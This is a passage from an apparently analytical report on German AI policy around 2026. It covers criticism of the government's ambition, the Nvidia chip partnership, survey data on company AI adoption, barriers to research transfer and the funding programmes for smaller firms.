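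Third place could also be far behind the leaders. In 2025, EU companies received the second-most AI venture capital in the world, but only about a tenth of what American companies received. Voters would learn more from a target for closing the gap with the leaders, such as reaching a certain share of American computing capacity by 2030, than from a rank.

### Lauterbach's criticism and the government's answers

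The best-known critic of the government's ambition in 2026 was Karl Lauterbach, who chairs the Bundestag's research committee. He is a former health minister and a member of the Social Democrats, one of the governing parties. In November he accused the government of too little ambition in AI funding, according to *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor* (2026). Cedar News' *Mich bestürzt das* (2026) ("this dismays me") traced his alarm to a research trip to the United States and China. It reported his view that Germany had been left behind and that the government must invest aggressively before it was too late.

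Lauterbach aimed his charge at the government as a whole, although his own party had said earlier in the year that EFI had confirmed the government's course. He sat in the cabinet from late 2021 to May 2025, when ministries were slow to spend the money they already had. EFI's investment figures support his diagnosis, but this slow spending suggests that a larger budget alone would not be enough.

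The government usually answers such criticism by pointing to the Hightech Agenda. In its formal response to EFI's 2025 report, the Bundesregierung (2026) presented the agenda as its response to growing technological competition and stressed that it had produced it in less than 100 days. Research minister Dorothee Bär had also promised speed, telling parliament in November 2025 that wide consultation must not make everything take "wahnsinnig lange" (insanely long) (*Zur Hightech-Agenda Deutschland*, 2025). By late May 2026, the government had launched almost half of the agenda's 76 flagship measures, according to *German government publishes technology roadmaps for six key technologies* (2026). At the August retreat, Bär described innovation policy as preparation for the future and as crucial to Germany's sovereignty and security.

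Launching about 38 measures in under a year is a respectable pace by the standards of the old strategy, but it does not answer a complaint about scale, because a measure can be large or tiny. The two sides largely agree on what is holding German AI back. The agenda's own website, High-Tech Agenda Germany's *Artificial intelligence*, lists slow commercialisation, missing infrastructure and dependence on non-European hardware and software.

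### The Nvidia cooperation

On 19 October 2026 the government announced a partnership with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. An investment of several hundred million euros will reportedly bring Nvidia chips to Germany, where companies are expected to use them for training models, industrial applications and robotics. Siemens and Deutsche Telekom are among the reported partners. The Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with expert comment, had asked researchers beforehand for their views on such a deal, and published their replies as Glauner, Ommer and colleagues' *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (2026).

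Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, thought the deal would quickly give German companies access to powerful technology, and that doing without Nvidia was currently unrealistic. But he warned against confusing the partnership with technological sovereignty, and wanted Europe to strengthen its own suppliers of hardware, infrastructure and software at the same time. Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision group at LMU Munich, called the cooperation a necessary interim step that must not become the end point. He thought Germany could gain real freedom of action by controlling the operation, data and use of the machines, even if the chips are American.

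EFI estimates that Nvidia has over 80 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and much AI software runs best on Nvidia's own programming platform. EFI notes that President Trump said in November 2025 that he wanted to stop sales of the company's newest chip abroad. Europe has some leverage because chip manufacturers around the world depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on optics and lasers from Germany's Zeiss and Trumpf.

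Glauner also considered the sum too small. By EFI's figures, the planned European gigafactories would cost €3–5 billion for about 100,000 H100 equivalents each, or €30,000 to €50,000 per unit, including buildings and other equipment. At that price, €500 million would buy 10,000 to 17,000 H100 equivalents, which is roughly half of Germany's documented capacity in 2025 but negligible compared with the American total.

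Experts disagree about whether a lack of computing capacity is the main obstacle. Schnitzer considers this capacity necessary for keeping up. Glauner thinks that capital, entrepreneurship and workable regulation matter more, and EFI reports that many experts see the shortage of usable data as Europe's biggest problem. The answer depends partly on what Germany wants to build. Ommer points out that the most advanced language models take far more resources to train and run than models for other kinds of data. Glauner would prefer Germany to focus on efficient models for robotics, automation and industry, where its companies already have valuable data and customers.

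## What surveys and interviews show about transfer to industry

Researchers in Germany publish more AI papers than those in any other EU country, but critics complain that too little of this work reaches companies. The best business statistics measure how many companies use AI at all, which is slightly different from how much of this research reaches them.

### AI use has more than tripled since 2023

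The share of German companies with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 11.6 percent in 2023 to 26.0 percent in 2025, according to the Eurostat surveys that EFI cites. Germany ranked eighth in the EU, behind Belgium and the Netherlands. Denmark ranked first with 42.0 percent.

The German share was 57.0 percent among large companies (250 or more employees), compared with an EU average of 55.0 percent. It was 35.6 percent among medium-sized companies (50 to 249), compared with 30.4 percent, and 23.1 percent among small ones (10 to 49), compared with 17.0 percent. Germany's lead is therefore widest among small companies, the group that critics often describe as the problem.

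*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) press release of 24 November, reported that the share of companies using AI had jumped again, to 37 percent. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026), from the trade publication Retail-News, cited the office's figures of 73 percent for large companies and 33 percent for small ones. The German average is now about where Finland's was a year earlier.

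Other surveys give very different levels of AI use. In September, the association Bitkom announced in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) that, for the first time, a majority of companies used AI. A year before, it had reported 36 percent in *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann 2026), from the state development bank KfW, found a share of only 20 percent among the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies. The employment research institute IAB asked only about generative AI, and its chart *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026) covers individual workplaces.

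| Survey | Who was asked | Year | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destatis | Companies with 10 or more employees | 2026 | 37% |
| Bitkom | Companies with 20 or more employees | 2026 | 57% |
| Zimmermann (KfW) | Mittelstand companies | Published 2026 | 20% |
| IAB | Workplaces, generative AI only | 2025 | 24% |

Bitkom leaves out companies with 10 to 19 employees, which probably explains part of the 20-point gap between its figure and the official one. Sampling error explains little of the gap, because a random sample of Bitkom's size, about 600 companies, has a margin of error of around four points. KfW's figure is probably low because KfW also surveys the very smallest firms. The official series is the safest one for tracking change over time.

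The OECD put AI use in Germany at 10.6 percent in 2021 and 12 percent in 2023, so it grew little during those years of the strategy. It rose sharply once chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely available. Ready-made software is therefore a more likely cause of the increase than German research funding, although nobody has separated the two effects.

### Why adoption is not transfer

In these statistics, a company that only uses an American chatbot counts the same as a manufacturer that worked with a university to build its own system for detecting faulty parts, although only the manufacturer is an example of transfer from German research.

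EFI warns that the surveys do not record how companies use AI, and that simple chat tools differ greatly from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. KfW's data suggest that most use is fairly basic. Zimmermann found that the most common applications in the Mittelstand were generating language (14 percent of companies) and recognising text (10 percent). Still, in a survey that Bitkom (2026) published in March, 52 percent of companies using AI said it had measurably contributed to their success. But in Bitkom's September survey, nine out of ten companies said they were only at the beginning with AI.

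In Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), 76 percent of AI-using companies said they use ChatGPT, 35 percent Microsoft Copilot and 28 percent Google's Gemini. Only 6 percent named the AI functions of the German software company SAP, and none named Mistral, the leading European model developer. Since 57 percent of all companies with 20 or more employees use AI, about 43 percent of all companies of that size use ChatGPT.

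A year earlier, 93 percent of companies had told Bitkom that they would prefer an AI provider from Germany. This preference evidently has little effect on which products they choose. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, argues that companies that want digital sovereignty must give European providers a chance, and that smaller, specialised systems are enough for many tasks.

These product figures do not prove that German research goes unused, because a question about well-known applications is likely to miss a custom inspection system from a Fraunhofer institute or AI built into a machine tool. Start-ups provide more direct evidence: the OECD cites German AI Association figures showing that 41.5 percent of AI start-ups come out of academic research, compared with 2.4 percent of all start-ups. By this measure, AI is one of the better fields for transfer.

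Research also seems to transfer most easily to companies that do research themselves. In an earlier KfW analysis, from February, Zimmermann (2026) found AI use especially common among larger Mittelstand companies and those with their own research and development. The OECD's interviewees said that university transfer offices were often understaffed and that universities still measured success mainly by publications, which gives researchers little reason to spend time on companies. The Länder are responsible for universities, but the Research Ministry could reward transfer when it awards project grants.

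### What holds companies back

Employers most often cite a shortage of AI skills as the obstacle to adopting AI, according to the OECD. Small and medium-sized companies often cannot find people to identify a use for AI, build the system and keep it running. But the OECD concluded that the scale of the shortage was largely unknown, because national skills studies did not look at AI specifically. The government would therefore be planning courses and professorships without knowing how many people companies need, or for which jobs.

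A shortage of skilled workers can also encourage companies to use AI. Employers in German manufacturing and finance were more likely to give this as a reason for adopting AI than those in the six other OECD countries surveyed.

Other surveys found that companies lack time as well as skills. According to the Stifterverband, a survey commissioned by EFI for its 2024 report found that a lack of time and staff was the most common obstacle both for manufacturers, 72 percent of whom named it, and for companies in the information economy, where 68 percent did. The Federal Network Agency also found that companies lacked time, skilled staff and legal certainty, while resistance from employees mattered less (Bundesnetzagentur 2025). The Research Ministry can pay for more AI graduates, but small companies must still free someone from daily business to work with them.

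The experts the OECD interviewed described some traditional companies as "too successful to innovate". Past success had made these companies complacent, and they knew of few examples to help them estimate the return on an investment in AI. One leading transfer institution said that most industrial projects stall at the proof of concept, a small trial to show that an idea can work. The company may then lack the staff to maintain the system and retrain it when production changes.

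Data is a further obstacle. In a position paper on AI in smaller companies, the savings banks association DSGV (2025) ranked Germany among the world leaders in applied AI research, but criticised these companies' data as often too poorly structured for AI.

To help small and medium-sized companies, the OECD recommended clearer guidance from data protection authorities, more open government data and small vouchers for introducing generative AI. It also wanted the government to turn the website of Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the Research Ministry founded in 2017, into an interactive guide, which the ministry could do on its own. Companies could use the guide to test how ready they are for AI, find a suitable programme and look up successful examples.

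A later country note on Germany, the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, is more favorable in tone but repeats the complaint about missing targets. It also reports that the government reached its goal of 100 additional AI professorships in 2022, and that the total was 150 by 2023.

### Four barriers and who can remove them

EFI describes several barriers that advice centres cannot remove, including limited access to computing. Public bodies run most of Germany's AI computing capacity, and EU state aid law allows companies to use it only for pre-competitive work, meaning research still some distance from a product. A start-up could therefore test an idea on a public supercomputer but would have to run its commercial service elsewhere. EFI wants a rule that permits commercial use.

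The Research Ministry cannot change state aid law, but it helps to finance the computers and can press for simpler access. *Wegweiser KI*, from the non-profit appliedAI Institute in Munich, recommended opening existing computers to small companies and start-ups before building new ones. The OECD suggested reserving part of the capacity for these companies and adding technical help.

Data protection is mainly a matter for the EU. Some German research models have non-commercial licences partly because developers are unsure how far they may train on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. EFI proposes allowing the use of data in principle and prohibiting only its misuse. It finds the present situation almost absurd, because American providers successfully sell models in Europe that they did not train by European rules. However, when the European Commission proposed simplifying the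 EU's digital laws in November 2025, members of the European Parliament and civil society groups warned that this could weaken fundamental rights.

Companies' reluctance to share data is harder to overcome through legislation. A good model for industrial machines often needs data from several manufacturers, who fear giving away trade secrets. EFI cites an April 2025 Bitkom survey in which only 9 percent of companies used data spaces, which are shared systems for exchanging data under agreed rules. Another 40 percent were considering using them.

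Federated learning is one technical solution. Each company trains the model on its own computers and shares only the updated parameters, so the original data stay with the company. The Research Ministry can fund work on such methods, but the Economics Ministry is responsible for Manufacturing-X, a data space for industry, and the EU is responsible for the data laws, which EFI says contradict each other.

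The remaining barrier is young companies' lack of money. Employees who receive shares in a German start-up must pay tax on them when they change employer, or after 15 years at the latest, even if they have not sold any. This tax rule, which is the Finance Ministry's responsibility, makes it harder for start-ups to attract experts with shares instead of high salaries.

The Economics Ministry's EXIST programme supports founders from universities. The OECD's interviewees considered it successful but slow and too centralised. Its support also ends before the expensive growth phase. More venture capital would not suit all German AI start-ups, because about half deliberately do without it, mainly to keep control of their decisions.

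### The government's programmes

The government has responded with programmes that advise companies, lend them computing power or pay for joint projects. The table combines the OECD's figures with EFI's figure for the European industrial AI project.

| Programme | Lead ministry | Public funding |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI competence centres | Research | €61 million a year, plus state funding |
| Grants for AI projects led by smaller companies (KI4KMU) | Research | €81 million |
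| Four AI service centres | Research | €64.7 million |
| Mittelstand-Digital centres | Economics | €216.7 million for 2021–2024 |
| European industrial AI project | Economics | €1 billion |
| Hubs for Tomorrow (advice and training) | Labour | €125 million for 2023–2026, including EU and state money |

The amounts cover different periods, and not all of the money goes to AI. The Mittelstand-Digital centres, for example, spent only €28.7 million of their budget on AI instructors. Besides helping companies, the competence centres are what the OECD describes as the core of Germany's AI research, so their budget is a poor measure of how much the Research Ministry spends on transfer.

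KI4KMU pays about half the cost of ambitious AI projects led by smaller companies, up to €1 million. By the time of the OECD's 2024 review, it had supported 61 projects involving 107 such companies, and each round had attracted six to eight times more applications than it could fund. Interviewees nevertheless complained that companies do not know which programmes exist. Companies with a developed idea probably find the grants, while those still working out what they could use AI for do not. Most projects were unfinished, so the OECD had no results to report. Even if all of them succeeded, 107 companies would be too few to noticeably change the national adoption rate.

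The AI service centres, which opened in late 2022, offer smaller companies and start-ups free computing and advice. They are meant to fund themselves after five years, so by about the end of 2027 it should be clear whether companies will pay for the services.

The best available figure on outcomes comes from an AI centre that two Fraunhofer institutes run jointly. About 250 companies had taken part in its programmes, and roughly 30 percent of the projects led to a working AI system in the company. That is a respectable rate for early trials, but it is also consistent with the complaint that most projects stall. Nobody knows how many of these companies would have introduced AI without Fraunhofer's help.

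EFI also cites a study of the European Digital Innovation Hubs, advice centres that the European Commission and the member states finance together. The study, by the Commission's research service, found that the hubs informed companies about possible uses of AI but needed better links to regulators. The Commission was assessing a programme it helps to finance, and informing a company is only the first step towards changing how it works.

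The newest programmes are meant to develop AI as well as spread it. Companies have been able to apply to the European industrial AI project since December 2025. The federal innovation agency SPRIND has started "Next Frontier AI" to support a new generation of AI companies. Both are too recent to judge by their results.

The causal evaluations that EFI found missing could start with KI4KMU, because its many rejected applicants provide a ready comparison group.
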